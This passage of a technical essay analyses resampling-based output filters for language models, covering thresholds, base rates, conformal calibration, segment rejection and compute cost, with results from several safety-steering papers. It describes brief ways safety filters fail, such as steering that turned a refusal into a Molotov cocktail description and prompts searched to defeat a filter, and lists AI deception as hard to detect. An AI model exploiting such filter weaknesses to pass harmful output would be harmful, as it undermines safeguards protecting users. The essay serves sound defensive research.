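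Pooling results from many prompts can also hide the problem. Suppose the behaviour has a base rate of 2% on half of the prompts and 99.9% on the other half, with both error rates still at 5%. If a developer draws one candidate per prompt and inspects the accepted ones, 5.2% will show the behaviour, because nearly all the accepted candidates come from the prompts with the 2% base rate. But the loop keeps drawing until every prompt has an output, so with an unlimited budget, 49% of its outputs would show the behaviour. The developer should therefore measure the residual rate on the loop's final outputs, so that each prompt counts equally.

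### A threshold that never fires

If the reference is the unconditioned base model, the ratio cannot exceed 1/π with consistent models, as derived in the previous section. A threshold at a ratio of 5, which is a behaviour score of 1.6, therefore rejects nothing once the base rate π passes 20%. The filter stops working on the prompts where the behaviour is most common, and its high acceptance rate there could be mistaken for evidence that the behaviour is rare.

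The filter weakens well before that point. This table gives the probability of the behaviour that a candidate must exceed before the filter rejects it:

| Base rate | Ratio of 5 to the unconditioned model | Ratio of 5 to the absence model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 36% |
| 18% | 90% | 52% |
| 50% | never rejects | 83% |
| 90% | never rejects | 98% |

Real pairs of models are often inconsistent, and their ratios can exceed 1/π. But if the program samples from the base model's full probabilities, a threshold of 5 can still reject at most 20% of the candidates for any prompt. To average the ratio over the program's outputs, we multiply each text's probability under the base model by its ratio and add up the results. Each product is the text's probability under the conditioned model, so the average is 1 for any conditioned model. If more than a fifth of the candidates had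 ratios above 5, the average would be greater than 1. At a base rate of 90%, even if the threshold rejected the full 20% and every rejected candidate were an insult, 88% of the accepted ones would still be insults.

One remedy is to use a model of the behaviour's absence as the reference. The resulting ratio has no upper limit, so outputs can exceed the threshold on any prompt. But the filter still lets more through on prompts with high base rates, as the last column shows.

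The other remedy is to convert the score into a probability of the behaviour with Bayes' rule and set the threshold on that. The filter then applies the same standard everywhere, such as rejecting any candidate with more than a 10% chance of being an insult. This requires an estimate of the base rate for each prompt. In principle, a developer with all three models can get one from a single candidate, because the base model's probability is a weighted average of the other two:

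π = [p(y) − p(y | not b)] / [p(y | b) − p(y | not b)]

In the insult example, suppose the base model produces sarcasm 9.2% of the time. The formula gives (9.2 − 4)/(30 − 4), or 20%, and the other kinds of reply would give the same result. With real models, the result would vary between candidates, and a large spread would indicate that the models are inconsistent with one another.

### What a calibrated probability guarantees

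A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequency of the behaviour. For example, of the candidates it assigns a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, 10% do show it. If the classifier is calibrated on a prompt, rejecting every candidate with a probability above t keeps the residual rate at or below t, because the residual rate is the average probability of the behaviour among accepted candidates, and no accepted candidate has a probability above t.

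The residual rate is usually well below t. At a base rate of 20%, the four kinds of reply in the example have these probabilities of being insults:

| Kind of reply | Share of all replies | Probability of being an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 10.8% | 93% |
| Sarcasm | 9.2% | 65% |
| Blunt criticism | 23% | 13% |
| Plain answers | 57% | 1.8% |

A threshold of 15% accepts blunt criticism and plain answers, and 5% of the accepted replies are insults.

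*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for false claims. A scorer rates its confidence in each claim of a response, assuming the earlier claims are true, and the response's score is the product of these ratings. If the ratings are calibrated, and later ratings carry no extra information about earlier claims, then accepting only scores of at least 90% means that at most 10% of accepted responses contain a false claim. The researchers call this degree of calibration unrealistic and use the result only as motivation.

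A conditional classifier is unlikely to do better without correction, because small errors add up over the tokens of a text. The developer can correct the scores by comparing them with labels on a sample of outputs. But a correction that holds on average over pooled candidates does not guarantee the loop's residual rate, because the loop returns one output for every prompt, including those on which it rejects nearly every candidate.

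### Accepting with a probability instead of a threshold

The filter could also accept each candidate with probability 1 − P(b | y). A reply with a 65% chance of being an insult would then pass 35% of the time. This is von Neumann's rule with p(y | not b) as its target, so accepted texts exactly follow the distribution of the base model's acceptable outputs. The overall acceptance rate is 1 − π.

In the example, this rule accepts 80% of candidates, the same share as the threshold. The accepted replies are 1% open abuse, 4% sarcasm, 25% blunt criticism and 70% plain answers, which matches the column for acceptable replies in the first table. Yet 8% of them are insults, compared with 5% under the threshold. The random draw depends only on the kind of reply, so it cannot separate insulting sarcasm from harmless sarcasm and accepts some of both.

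Random acceptance preserves variety, while the threshold removes all sarcasm, including the harmless part. If avoiding the behaviour matters more than keeping every style of acceptable text, the threshold is the better choice. If the models are perfect and you can tell from the text alone whether it shows the behaviour, every probability is 0 or 1 and the two rules are identical.

### How much the filter changes everything else

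With error rates of 5% and a base rate of 2%, the filter's KL divergence from the base model, −ln Z, is 0.07. Each accepted output becomes more likely than under the base model by a factor of 1/Z, which is 1.07. At a base rate of 90%, the divergence is 1.97 and the factor is 7.1.

The factor 1/Z also limits how much filtering can increase the share of outputs with unrelated faults. If 3% of the base model's outputs contain a wrong date, for example, then at most 3.2% of the filtered outputs can contain one on the first prompt. On the second prompt, the share could rise to 21% if every output with a wrong date passed the filter.

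Best-of-n selection changes the distribution on every prompt, even if all the candidates are acceptable. If no two candidates tie, its divergence from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the lowest-scoring texts become almost n times as likely. For four draws, the divergence is 0.64. On a given prompt, a threshold filter changes the distribution less than best-of-four if it accepts more than 53% of candidates, and more if it accepts fewer.

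Welbl and colleagues derive a related limit for a filter that accepts every text with at least some small probability ε. The loss per token, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts real documents, rises by at most −ln(ε)/n for a document of n tokens. With ε at one in 10,000 and a document of 100 tokens, the maximum rise is 0.09. Lowering ε to one in 100 million only doubles that maximum, even though the filter then almost never accepts a text it should reject. Loss per token is therefore a poor way to detect what a filter removes, because a whole category of long documents could almost disappear from the output with little effect on the loss.

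### Value-filtered decoding: a threshold at every token

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply a threshold while the model is still writing. They define the value of an unfinished response as the probability that it will be safe if the unsteered model completes it. Generation then works as follows:

1. The program draws a token from the model's usual distribution and estimates the value of the response with that token added.
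2. If the value is at least c, the program keeps the token and moves on to the next one.
3. If the value is below c, the program draws up to 39 more candidates for the same position and keeps the first that passes.
4. If none passes, the program keeps the candidate with the highest value.

This distribution is the closest to the model's own among all next-token distributions that avoid low-value tokens. If the values are exact, the filter can't make responses less safe on average. But like token masking, it does not produce the same distribution as filtering complete texts.

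The main theoretical result limits unnecessary interventions, which are cases where the filter blocks a token in a response that would have ended safely. For a prompt whose base rate of unsafe responses is π, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

[c / (1 − c)] × [π / (1 − π)]

With c at 0.5, the limit is 2% for a base rate of 2%, but 100% for a base rate of 50%, where it guarantees nothing.

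The proof divides the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses by its probability among safe ones. A conditional classifier computes this same ratio when its reference is an absence model. By Bayes' rule, the value falls below c exactly when the ratio rises above [(1 − c)/c] × [(1 − π)/π]. The ratio starts at 1 before the first token, and each new token multiplies it by that token's probability in unsafe responses divided by its probability in safe ones. Averaged over the tokens of safe responses, this multiplier is 1, so the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and behaves this way has probability at most 1/L of ever reaching a level L.

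The same argument gives a simple way to set a conditional classifier's threshold. If the absence model is exact, at most one acceptable candidate in 20 ever reaches a ratio of 20, so a threshold at that ratio (a behaviour score of 3.0) keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5% on every prompt. This method needs no labelled data or estimate of the base rate, but it does not limit the miss rate.

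#### Why an estimated value breaks the limit

Nobody can compute the true value, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate it from the language model's internal activations. The network's errors may not average out across tokens, so the estimated ratio may drift upwards during safe responses, and Ville's inequality then no longer applies. In their tests, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. An imperfect absence model would cause the same failure in a conditional classifier.

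They fix this with conformal risk control, which sets a threshold from examples instead of relying on the accuracy of the estimates. The developer collects safe responses from the unsteered model and records the lowest estimated value each one reaches. With 99 such responses and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of these minima. A new safe response from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its minimum falls below the threshold 5% of the time.

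This works for any estimator, but a poor one assigns low values to many safe responses, which forces the threshold down and lets more unsafe text through. The guarantee holds only on average over prompts like those in the sample, not for each prompt. It does not cover a user who searches for prompts that defeat the filter, because those prompts come from a different distribution.

A whole-output filter can use the same procedure. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest behaviour score among 99 acceptable candidates gives a false rejection rate of 5%. To control the miss rate instead, the developer needs 99 candidates that show the behaviour, and sets the threshold just below their fifth-lowest score. Those candidates must come from the base model on realistic prompts, because examples from elsewhere may be easier to recognise than the model's own.

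#### The experiments

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with moderately sized assistant models on three prompt sets containing many harmful requests. They filtered tokens with a separately trained classifier rather than whole outputs with a conditional one. A language model labelled the responses for both the value estimator's training and the final evaluation, and the researchers agreed with its labels in 256 of 280 sample cases. One experiment compared the method with Controlled Decoding, which raises the probabilities of high-value tokens without forbidding any.

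| Prompts | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, Controlled Decoding | Unsafe, value filter | Target for interventions on safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 65% |

The value filter did better on all three, although Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest setting the researchers used elsewhere. To cut unsafe responses this far, the researchers had to let the filter disturb between 45% and 85% of the responses that were already safe, as the last column shows.

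A strict limit on interventions removed most of the benefit:

| Target for interventions on safe responses | Unsafe, HH-RLHF | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Unchanged responses, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 13.5% | 83% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 64% |
| 45% | 6.5% | 10% | 44% |
| 65% | 4% | 7.5% | 31% |

The standard errors on the unsafe shares are one to three percentage points, so the filter had no measurable effect on safety in either set at the 5% target. The measured intervention rates closely followed the targets, so the conformal method controlled the intervention rate as intended.

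At the 5% target, the filter detected and changed most of the unsafe responses on HH-RLHF, but the results were still unsafe about as often as before. It changed 17% of all responses. Safe responses made up 84% of the total, and changing 5% of those accounts for about four of the 17 percentage points. The other 13 must have come from the 16% of responses that were unsafe. A likely reason for the failure is that a low threshold only requires each token to leave some chance of a safe ending, so the opening that led towards harm stays in place. A resampling loop would discard the whole response, including the opening.

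Changing the continuation can also make a response worse. In one published example, the unsteered model declined to discuss how to make a Molotov cocktail. With the filter, the model began the same way but then started to describe one.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding random noise as large as the normal variation in the estimated values raised the share of unsafe responses from 6.5% to 15%. On HH-RLHF, the noise had little effect. The value filter produced fewer unsafe responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, with and without noise. An error in a token's estimated value affects the filter only if it moves the token across the threshold, whereas any error changes the token's probability under reweighting.

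### How the fallback changes the guarantee

The results for accepted outputs hold no matter which draw produced them. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) proves this for a method that samples from a fixed set of permitted outputs: any sample accepted within the budget follows the target distribution, and all the distortion comes from cases where every draw fails. If a share F of prompts exhausts the budget, then

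overall rate = (1 − F) × residual rate + F × rate of the behaviour in fallback outputs

With a base rate of 90%, error rates of 5% and a budget of four draws, the program rejects all four candidates on 55% of attempts. If it then returns one of them at random, 69% of all outputs show the behaviour, far more than the residual rate of 32%. If it returns a refusal instead, the overall rate is 15%, but more than half of users get no answer.

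Returning a rejected text also undermines KL divergence as a measure of closeness to the target. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that the KL divergence from a target with hard constraints is infinite if the system can produce an output that the target rules out, however rarely.

Emmenegger and colleagues build the refusal into the sampling. Like the resampling loop, their method targets the filtered distribution of whole responses, but it scores them with another language model's confidence ratings instead of a conditional classifier. Before filtering, they mix the model's outputs with a refusal that always passes the filter and has a fixed probability β, usually 10%, so each draw in a loop has that chance of being a refusal.

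The effect depends on the prompt. With a base rate of 99.9% and error rates of 5%, the filter rejects nearly all of the model's own responses, so the system often reaches the refusal before it accepts one of them. It refuses 69% of the time, and the share of outputs showing the behaviour falls from 98% to 31%. With a base rate of 2%, it refuses 11% of the time, usually unnecessarily.

The researchers then choose the threshold from labelled examples:

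1. They draw 20 responses to each calibration prompt, score them and label any that contain a false claim.
2. For each prompt and each possible threshold, they calculate the share of accepted responses that contain a false claim, with the refusal counted as an accepted and correct response of weight β.
3. They replace each share with the highest value found at that threshold or any stricter one. This is necessary because a stricter threshold can remove a correct response and leave a false one in place.
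4. They average over the prompts, add one imaginary prompt on which every output is false, and choose the loosest threshold at which the average stays within the target.

Every prompt has equal weight in the average, so an easy prompt counts no more than a hard one. For new prompts from the same source, the method guarantees that the average share of outputs with a false claim stays within the target. This guarantee is exact if the system picks its output from 20 fresh responses and the refusal. If the system can keep sampling indefinitely, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of responses per calibration prompt grows.

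In tests on 682 biographies and solutions to 500 mathematics problems, all written by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the method met its target at every level, but refusals count as correct. If a system refuses half of the time and 10% of all its outputs contain a false claim, then 20% of its actual answers do. The tests compared the method with an earlier one that deletes doubtful claims from a response and keeps the rest. On the biographies, a language model acting as judge preferred the new method's answers, but preferred the earlier method once refusals counted. When the new method did answer, its biographies were slightly more likely than the earlier method's to contain an error. On mathematics, where deleting a step can ruin a solution, filtering whole responses produced more complete solutions at strict targets.

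A further test on the biographies limited the loop to 50 draws and compared two fallbacks for when it ran out. In one, the system refused. In the other, a pessimistic version, each exhausted budget counted as a false response that had passed the filter. With refusal as the fallback, the outputs met the target for every value of β. With the pessimistic fallback, they met it when β was 10% or 20%, but missed strict targets as β approached zero. The results differ because the loop is more likely to run out of draws when β is small. At a β of 10%, the chance of 50 draws without a refusal is 0.5%, so the fallback hardly matters. At 1% it would be 61%, and on prompts where the filter rejects nearly everything, the fallback would determine most of the outputs.

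## What resampling costs, and when it cannot succeed

How often the loop exhausts its budget depends on the size of the budget and the prompt's acceptance rate Z. Every draw passes with probability Z, regardless of earlier failures. The loop makes one draw, and with probability 1 − Z it is back where it started, so the expected number of draws E satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − Z) × E

and therefore E = 1/Z. The chance that K draws all fail is (1 − Z)^K. With miss and false rejection rates of 5%, this gives:

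| Base rate | Acceptance rate | Average draws, no limit | Chance that four draws all fail | Draws for a 99% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93% | 1.07 | 0.002% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 6% | 7 |
| 90% | 14% | 7.1 | 55% | 31 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 19.6 | 81% | 89 |

The number of draws in the last row is misleadingly low. Only one output in 1,000 is acceptable on that prompt, so a perfect classifier would need 1,000 draws on average. The imperfect classifier stops after about 20 because it accepts 5% of the bad outputs, and nearly everything it returns shows the behaviour.

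An output accepted after many rejections is more likely to show the behaviour than one accepted on the first draw. Suppose 1% of a system's prompts have a base rate of 99.9% and the rest, the ordinary prompts, have a base rate of 2%. Of the outputs accepted on the first draw, 0.16% show the behaviour. Of those accepted on the fifth draw, 94% do, because hardly any ordinary prompt produces four rejections in a row. Returning a refusal after four rejections would prevent these late acceptances, and only about two in 100,000 ordinary prompts would be refused.

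If the system refuses when every draw is rejected, a bigger budget can raise the overall rate of the behaviour, because answers replace refusals and some of those answers show the behaviour. At a base rate of 90%, 15% of the system's responses show the behaviour with a budget of four draws, and the rate rises towards 32% as the budget grows.

A developer can also use the draw counts to find difficult prompts. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, which applies rejection to single tokens, notes that the number of tries up to and including the first acceptance is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. But a developer who averaged the reciprocals of these counts would overestimate Z. If Z is 0.5, for instance, the reciprocals average 0.69.

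### The cost of one draw

A scoring pass is faster than writing the candidate, but it takes about as much arithmetic if the scoring model is as large as the generator. In that case, an accepted output takes 2/Z times as much arithmetic as an unfiltered one with one scoring pass per candidate, and 3/Z times as much with two. At a base rate of 2%, these factors are 2.1 and 3.2. At 90%, they are 14 and 21. Using two scoring models, each a tenth of the generator's size, would reduce the factor at 2% to 1.3.

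Users may notice the delay more than the computation. A chatbot normally displays its reply as it writes, but a whole-output filter must withhold the text until it has scored the last token. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and a reply has 500 tokens, the user waits ten seconds for the first word. At a base rate of 90%, the average wait is over a minute if the program writes candidates one at a time.

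Generating several candidates in parallel shortens the wait but uses more computation. With eight candidates at once and a base rate of 90%, at least one passes 70% of the time. The program should number the candidates in advance and return the passing one with the lowest number. Returning whichever passing candidate finished first would favour short replies, so the outputs would no longer follow the filtered distribution.

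### Rejecting whole outputs or segments

A program can also score a text in segments and redraw only those that fail. Suppose an output has 20 segments, each with an independent 90% chance of passing. A complete draft passes with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so redrawing the whole output until it passes takes 8.2 drafts on average, or about 164 segments. Redrawing only the failed segments takes an average of 20/0.9, or about 22 segments. For an output twice as long, redrawing the whole output takes about 2,700 segments, and redrawing only the failed ones takes about 44.

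A program can avoid some of this waste without redrawing segments. If the rule rejects a text for its worst segment, the program can abandon a draft at the first failed segment and start again from the prompt. In the 20-segment example, this takes 72 segments on average and produces exactly the same distribution as scoring complete drafts. It doesn't work in general when the score is summed over the whole text, because a running total above the threshold can still fall below it later.

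*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) goes further for outputs that must obey a strict rule, such as a grammar. The program stores every opening it has found to be invalid, subtracts the probability of those openings from the model's distribution, and samples from what is left. It therefore never repeats a known invalid opening, and its outputs still follow the filtered distribution exactly. A behaviour filter would gain less from this method, because an insult in the last sentence rules out only that one long text, which the model would almost never have written again.

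#### What segment rejection loses

Like token masking, resampling one segment at a time changes the distribution when an early segment affects later ones. Suppose a model uses two openings equally often. The first leads to the unwanted behaviour 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, but neither opening is objectionable in itself. A perfect filter on whole outputs accepts half of all drafts: 5% that have the first opening and 45% that have the second. The openings therefore make up 10% and 90% of the accepted texts. If the program instead keeps the opening and redraws only the ending, each opening still appears half the time.

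Segment rejection also takes more computation here. The whole-output loop generates two drafts on average, or four segments. The segment loop generates one opening, then an average of ten endings if it drew the first opening or 1.1 if it drew the second, for an overall average of 6.6 segments.

Keeping a bad opening also weakens an imperfect filter. When both of the filter's error rates are 5%, the whole-output loop has a residual rate of 5%, while the segment loop's is 32% after the first opening and 0.6% after the second, an average of 16%.

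*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes the same distortion in a filter that removes non-standard tokenizations of a text.

### Judging a segment by where it leads

The distortion disappears if the program keeps each segment with probability V, the probability that the base model, continuing from the text so far, will finish with an output that passes the filter. In the example, V is 10% after the first opening and 90% after the second, so the openings the program keeps are split 10% to 90%, as in the whole-output loop.

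The same rule works for any number of segments. When the program keeps segments in proportion to V, each segment's probability becomes its probability under the base model, multiplied by V after the segment and divided by V before it. When we multiply these probabilities over the whole text, every intermediate V appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels, leaving p(y) × V(end) / V(start). V(start) is the acceptance rate Z, and V(end) is 1 for a passing text and 0 for any other. A passing text therefore has probability p(y)/Z and any other text has probability 0, which is the filtered distribution.

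A conditional classifier is well suited to estimating V, because it can score an unfinished text. If the filter is perfect and the unconditioned base model is the reference, then

V = 1 − π × p(text so far | b) / p(text so far)

where π is the base rate before the first segment. In the example, π is 50%. The first opening begins half of all outputs and 90% of those that show the behaviour, so the ratio is 1.8 and V is 10%. The formula requires the right base rate and a conditioned model that represents complete texts showing the behaviour, including their harmless openings. A model conditioned only on offensive sentences would not recognise a polite opening that usually leads to one.

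*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives algorithms for both forms of rejection, one for complete outputs and one for single steps with an approximate V. When there are too many possible next steps to list, the second algorithm chooses each step by rejection sampling and allows each an equal share of the total sampling error.

Errors in V still change the result. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that rejection at every step samples exactly from the distribution defined by the predicted values. That distribution is close to the ideal one only if the predictions are good. The number of proposals can also be very large. If the log-scale scores are known only to lie between −3 and 3, the guarantee allows about 400 proposals per step.

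### Segment rejection in practice

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) tests segment rejection with a separately trained reward model, which rates how good a text is. The program draws a block with a fixed number of tokens, and the reward model rates the text up to the end of that block. If the rating r reaches a threshold τ, the program keeps the block. Otherwise it keeps the block with probability exp((r − τ)/β), so a block whose rating falls short by β still passes 37% of the time. The threshold rises steadily over the text, so early blocks are easier to accept. The researchers note that reward models trained on complete responses can misjudge partial ones, so they chose models meant for scoring unfinished text.

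The STARS paper compared its method with best-of-n selection from about ten complete responses, a number chosen to match the computation STARS used. The tests used six models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of prompts, mostly with 300 prompts each, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. On HH-RLHF, STARS beat ordinary sampling in 63% to 73% of decided comparisons, and best-of-n did so in 64% to 75%. STARS had the higher win rate in ten of the 18 combinations of model and prompt set, and no gap exceeded 3.2 percentage points. The sampling error on each win rate is roughly 2.6 points, so the two methods performed about equally. The tests did not show the large reduction in computation seen in the 20-segment example, but that example compares the computation needed to pass a fixed filter, while the tests compared quality for a fixed amount of computation.

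*Self-Step Rejection*, the method in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, has stronger results, but they concern errors in mathematical reasoning rather than safety. Its judge shares the generator's network. To train the judge, the researchers had the generator finish each partial solution up to 16 times and estimated how often it reached the right answer. They labelled a step as bad if it was the first to bring that success rate clearly below 70% of its starting level. The judge therefore learns to assess a step by its effect on the chance of reaching the right answer, much like V.

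The program allows eight candidates per step and 12 rejections per problem. The researchers tested it on 293 competition problems from five benchmarks:

| Generator | Accuracy, ordinary sampling | Self-Step Rejection | Tokens generated | Rejecting at random | Best method using several full solutions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21× | 54.5% | 65.1% | 8.24× |
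| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% | 1.40× | 20.9% | 32.5% | 8.06× |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% | 1.28× | 60.3% | 70.6% | 7.34× |

Random rejection did much worse than the trained judge, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right steps to redraw. With Qwen3-14B, the program rejected 21% of candidates. It used all eight attempts on only 0.4% of steps and used up the rejection budget on 3% of problems. A full run took 1.26 hours instead of 1.09. The increase was small partly because the judge processes only the new tokens of each candidate and reuses saved results for the rest.

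Accuracy was about 64% with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but the gain disappeared with steps of 512 tokens or fewer. In another test, the researchers also labelled every later step as bad once a solution had gone wrong. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, and the program generated 1.62 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Redrawing the later steps could not remove the earlier error that had damaged them.

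Resampling takes little extra compute only if most candidates are good. In the researchers' measurements, only 6% to 11.5% of candidate steps were clearly worse than the best alternative. When a prompt makes an unwanted behaviour likely, a much larger share of candidates will be bad, so resampling will take more compute.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that the base model produces an acceptable output for a given prompt. With a perfect filter, the average number of draws needed is one divided by the coverage. If coverage is one in a million and each draw takes ten seconds, finding an acceptable output takes about 116 days on average. An imperfect filter would finish sooner by returning a bad output. For most of the outputs it accepts to be acceptable, its miss rate (the share of bad outputs it accepts) would have to be below about one in a million. A better classifier can recognize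 acceptable outputs more reliably, but it doesn't change how often the base model produces them.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested a case of low coverage in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026). They gave adversarial prompts from the Hades benchmark to three models that reason in text about images. Partway through the reasoning, they drew up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the one that a separate safety model scored highest. Even the best of 20 stayed below the safety threshold. When they inserted the words "Wait, think safely" before sampling, two candidates were enough to cross it.

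The safe continuations therefore existed, but the models rarely produced them in that context. The exact rate is uncertain because, for any one prompt, 20 failures in a row rule out only acceptance rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The draws also continued from reasoning already under way, so the experiment does not show how often a fresh start from the prompt would have succeeded. The models were also reasoning models with further training, not base models.

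The full method, SafeThink, checks each reasoning step and inserts the phrase only after a step fails. Across the tested models, it cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 44% to 5.3%, while accuracy on a mathematics benchmark stayed at about 63.5%. Inserting the phrase only within the first one to three steps was usually enough. "Wait, think again", which does not mention safety, did not work. Replies took between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds longer on average. The researchers selected the phrase using 500 held-out examples from the same four benchmarks they used for evaluation, so it may work less well against other attacks.

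Steering text can make a failing resampling loop succeed by changing the distribution it draws from. However, the accepted outputs then follow the steered model's filtered distribution, which may differ from the original model's in style and content.

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, raise coverage by putting high-scoring outputs back into the prompt. They treat a language model as a mixture of the writers in its training data. Suppose 1% of the writers give acceptable answers half the time and the others never do. The first acceptable answer then takes 200 draws on average. With that answer in the prompt, the model can imitate the writers who give acceptable answers, and the next one takes two draws on average. This helps a system that needs several outputs, or that can learn from partly successful ones. It doesn't help a filter that stops at the first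 acceptable output, because that output still takes 200 draws on average.

### The theory of truncated rejection sampling

Von Neumann's rule needs a number M at least as large as every ratio between the target and the base probabilities. For some targets, the largest ratio is too high to be practical. Truncated rejection sampling uses a smaller M and always accepts a text whose ratio exceeds it. Suppose the target gives a probability of 50% to a text that the base model produces 1% of the time. Von Neumann's rule needs M = 50 and takes 50 draws on average. Truncated sampling with M = 10 takes about 17 draws, but the text makes up only 17% of the outputs.

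*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study how well any sampling procedure can do with an imperfect scorer. Its main quantity is a coverage coefficient, the average ratio between target and base probabilities over texts drawn from the target. The coefficient rises as the target becomes harder to reach. For a yes-or-no filter, every accepted text has a ratio of 1/Z, so the coefficient is also 1/Z, which is the expected number of draws. Truncating the ratio at or above 1/Z changes nothing. A budget of ln(1/ε)/Z draws is enough to keep the chance of exhausting it below ε.

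If none of N candidates passes, their algorithm returns one more draw without scoring it. The theory makes N large enough that this is rare, but it would matter a great deal in a safety filter with a small budget. At a base rate of 90% and a budget of four, 64% of all outputs would show the behaviour.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall in true quality smaller than about

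¼ × √(C × ε²)

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. With a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a coefficient of 100, the limit is 0.025. The scorer's average error can be small because it judges common texts well, while the target consists mostly of rare texts that it judges badly.

In best-of-n selection, drawing more texts can make the output worse. The upper bound on the method's shortfall has two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because the program is more likely to find a good text. The other grows with √n, because the program is also more likely to find a text the scorer overrates. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell. A variant that limits how far the output distribution can move from the base model's avoided the decline. A fixed threshold also avoids the problem,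 since the distribution of accepted texts does not depend on how many draws are allowed.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute Huang and colleagues' finding that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result even with an ideal n. They measure success by how often an output beats one from the base model, and the scorer's error by how often it misranks pairs. By those measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, though too many draws still do harm. Their error measure suits a behaviour score, since a threshold filter also depends only on the ranking. The dispute matters little here, because both groups agree that best-of-n can be optimal when outputs are simply right or wrong.

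*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to preferences that can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Coverage and scorer error again set the limit, but the paper's coverage coefficient is the largest over all possible targets, which equals one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely output. The five-word insult in the earlier example had a log-probability of −17, so the coefficient is above 24 million. The guarantee requires more draws than that, so it has little bearing on free text.

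### Resampling compared with training

Training the filtered behaviour into the model takes more resources at the start but fewer per request. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the main obstacles are that training needs heavy computation, large preference datasets, and access to the model's weights, which many companies do not provide. A conditional classifier that uses the generator as its reference also needs access to the generator's token probabilities.

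Over enough requests, fine-tuning the model on filtered outputs takes less computation than running the resampling loop. For a rough estimate, suppose a developer fine-tunes once on 10,000 filtered outputs, training on a text takes three times as much computation as reading it, and each candidate gets one scoring pass. At a base rate of 2%, producing the outputs and training on them takes as much computation as the loop's extra work on about 45,000 requests. At 90%, the figure falls to about 13,000, because each request needs many more drafts. Labelling, testing and failed training runs would raise both figures.

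A filter may also need a lot of compute to train. The judge in Self-Step Rejection took about 200 hours to train for each generator on one machine with H200 chips. A conditional classifier that works by prompting a model avoids this training.

Quamar and colleagues compared STARS with fine-tuning. On positive film reviews, its win rate over ordinary sampling was between 8.7 and 14.9 points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning. On HH-RLHF, it beat direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, by 3.3 points for one model and 4.3 for another. But for each request, STARS used about as much computation as generating ten responses, whereas a fine-tuned model generates one.

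The two approaches also work together. If fine-tuning reduced the base rate on a difficult prompt from 90% to 10%, a filter with 5% error rates would need 1.2 draws instead of 7.1, and its residual rate would fall from 32% to 0.6%. The accepted outputs would then follow the fine-tuned model's distribution, including any unintended changes from the training.

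## Whether the model represents the behaviour well enough

The resampling loop depends on the behaviour score, and the score comes from a trained network's estimates rather than from true probabilities. For it to separate unwanted candidates from acceptable ones, four premises have to hold:

1. The model has learnt the behaviour well enough to predict text that shows it.
2. The condition picks out that behaviour, and not just the topic, style or kind of speaker that usually goes with it.
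3. The model's probabilities are calibrated, or their errors mostly cancel in the ratio.
4. The prompt and the candidate contain enough evidence to tell the behaviour from its absence.

Nobody appears to have tested all four for this kind of filter. A rough assessment of four behaviours shows where each is likely to fail. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

| Behaviour | Learnt from training text? | What else the condition may select | Calibration | Evidence in the text |
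|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Yes, unless the developer removed it | Swearing, forum style | Correctable with labelled comments | Usually enough, except for sarcasm and quotation |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Praise, a warm tone | Uncertain | Enough only if the model knows the right answer |
| A false statement beyond the model's knowledge | Falsehood in general, but not this fact | Hoaxes, satire | Possibly good | None |
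| Deception by an AI | Largely from fiction and speculation | Robots, villains, dramatic speeches | Unknown, for lack of labelled cases | Often none |

### Learning the behaviour

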